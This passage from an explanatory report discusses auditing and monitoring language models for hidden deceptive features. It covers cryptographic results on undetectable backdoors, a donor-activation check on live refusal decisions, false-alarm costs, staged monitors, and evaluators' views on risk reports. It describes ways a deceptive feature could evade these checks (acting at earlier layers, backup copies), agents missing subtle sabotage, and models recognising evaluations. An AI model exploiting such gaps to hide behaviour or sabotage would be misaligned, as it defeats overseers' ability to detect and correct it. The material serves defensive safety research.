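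These success rates should be discounted somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the agent for the root cause of the model's misalignment, which implied there was something to find, so its successes do not indicate how often it would flag a normal model as misaligned. Finetuning on narrow data can also leave conspicuous traces in a model's activations, which would make planted motives easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Audits also miss some planted behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises a study in which audits caught open sabotage only when people read the transcripts, and automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage.

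### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some limits would remain even with better tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two theorems about classifiers from a dishonest trainer, who keeps a secret key and can use it to change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly.

One theorem shows that if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and nobody who can only submit inputs will find, with a feasible amount of computation, even one input on which it differs from the clean version. The other theorem covers a training method that draws the network's first layer at random and trains only the last. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a backdoor added during this training stays hidden even from someone with the weights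 and the training data.

Suppose an efficient procedure always returned a correct limit on how much a slight change of input can move the output, and that this limit was usually small for clean models. A correct limit for a backdoored model has to be large, so anyone could tell the two apart by comparing limits, which contradicts the theorem. For models of this kind, any efficient procedure must therefore return limits that are either sometimes wrong or usually too loose, even for clean models, to rule out a backdoor.

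The theorem about weights covers a much simpler network than a language model, and both theorems apply only to backdoors that a trainer plants on purpose. A deceptive feature that develops in ordinary training has no cryptographic key protecting it, so it may be easier to find.

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when defence against backdoors is possible. Their defender inspects the function and one input at the moment of use, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the altered function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.

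With unlimited computation, defence is then possible if ε, the fraction of ordinary inputs that the alteration affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. If it is 1,000, the alteration would have to affect far fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000.

With realistic computation, defence works for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If a strong form of program scrambling is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so no efficient defence would work for every network either, though one might work for the networks that training usually produces. The positive results may also not carry over to deceptive features, because they assume that triggers are chosen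 at random and nobody chooses a deceptive feature's trigger that way.

### Checking live decisions

A deceptive feature can stay hidden only while it has no effect. When it turns a refusal into compliance, something inside the model has to change the decision, and the operator can look for that change on the live request. This avoids having to imagine the trigger in advance, because the user has just supplied it. The check could work as follows:

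1. Record the activation vector at the chosen site as the model processes the request.
2. Replace its unnamed part with that of a donor and rerun the later layers.
3. Raise an alarm if the model would have refused with the donor's activity but complies with its own.

Here the donors should come from tests. If a feature for "real use" is active on all live traffic, swapping in the unnamed part from a live donor leaves that feature active and the decision unchanged. If the model still complies with the unnamed part from every test donor, no difference between this request's unnamed part and theirs at this site produced the compliance. That is a stronger conclusion about one decision than any average over 2,000 requests could support.

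The bound still applies to only one site. A deceptive feature in an earlier layer could switch off the "harmful request" feature before layer 20. The check would then correctly show that the model complies because no harm was detected, but it would miss the deceptive feature that prevented detection. Checks at several layers would help, though a backup copy of the deceptive feature could still hide its effect.

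The check misses misnamed features because it leaves named features in place. An operator could instead keep only the features that are a legitimate reason for the decision, such as "harmful request", and replace everything else, named or not. A feature for dates would then be replaced even if it had a good description. But the model also needs to represent the language and topic of a request to answer it, so this stricter check would disturb many more ordinary decisions.

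### False alarms and cost

In the running example, 300 of 20,000 reruns changed compliance to refusal. If live requests behaved the same way, a check using one donor per request would produce 15,000 alarms in a million requests. Suppose a deceptive feature acts on one request in a million and the check always catches it. The operator would have to find one real case among about 15,000 false ones. For one alarm in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate could be at most nine in a million.

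Using ten donors and requiring all ten to restore the refusal might reduce false alarms, depending on how the 300 flips are spread across requests. If 300 requests each flip with only one of the ten donors, almost no false alarms will remain. If 30 requests flip with every donor, the operator will still get 15,000 false alarms. The operator therefore has to measure this spread before relying on the check.

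Checking a single token takes little compute. In a model with 40 layers, a rerun from layer 20 takes about half the compute of processing one token, because the results for earlier tokens stay in memory. Ten donors take as much compute as five tokens, or 1% of a 500-token reply. But this checks only how the reply begins. For an agent that could take a harmful step at any point, checking every token with ten donors would multiply the run's compute by six.

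Companies already limit the cost of monitoring by running cheap checks first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes and passes cases on to a reviewing model, then an investigating agent, then a further automated investigation, and finally people. Probes cost far less than having a language model read everything, and according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them as a first stage against jailbreaks.

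Such a sequence could also sort the alarms from donor checks. If two later stages each filter out 99% of false alarms, only one or two of the 15,000 remain. If each stage also passes on 90% of real cases, the operator keeps 81% of them. These figures assume the stages' errors are independent, but a deceptive reply that looks harmless might get past both.

A probe can't replace the donor check, because it learns from labelled examples, and a deceptive feature nobody has seen may have none. Shone and Dunlap tried building detectors without labels by choosing neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These detectors generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Choosing the neurons still requires an idea of what to look for.

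### What evaluators and developers conclude

Developers do not currently claim that reading a model's internals rules out deception. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which would include a deceptive feature, it argues only that the expected harm is low. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company thinks, and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

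Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

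The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. Its main argument will weaken as models become more capable, and more of the assurance would then have to come from monitoring and bounds.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team no longer concentrates on fully explaining how models work. This has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is working well enough that the company runs monitors based on it. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

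Methods that examine a model's internals are increasingly needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, so reading transcripts reveals less. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

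### The statement a bound supports

For the running example, the statement has three conditions:

1. Whenever the deceptive feature acts, it lies in the unnamed part of the activity after layer 20 at the request's last token, as the stated dictionary and list of names define that part.
2. Replacing it there with activity that lacks it reverses the decision, so it has not already acted through an earlier layer and has no backup elsewhere.
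3. It is active on the same share of requests in real use as in the tests, and that share is below 94.8%.

If all three hold, then with 95% confidence the feature determines at most 5.2% of the model's choices between refusing and complying in real use.
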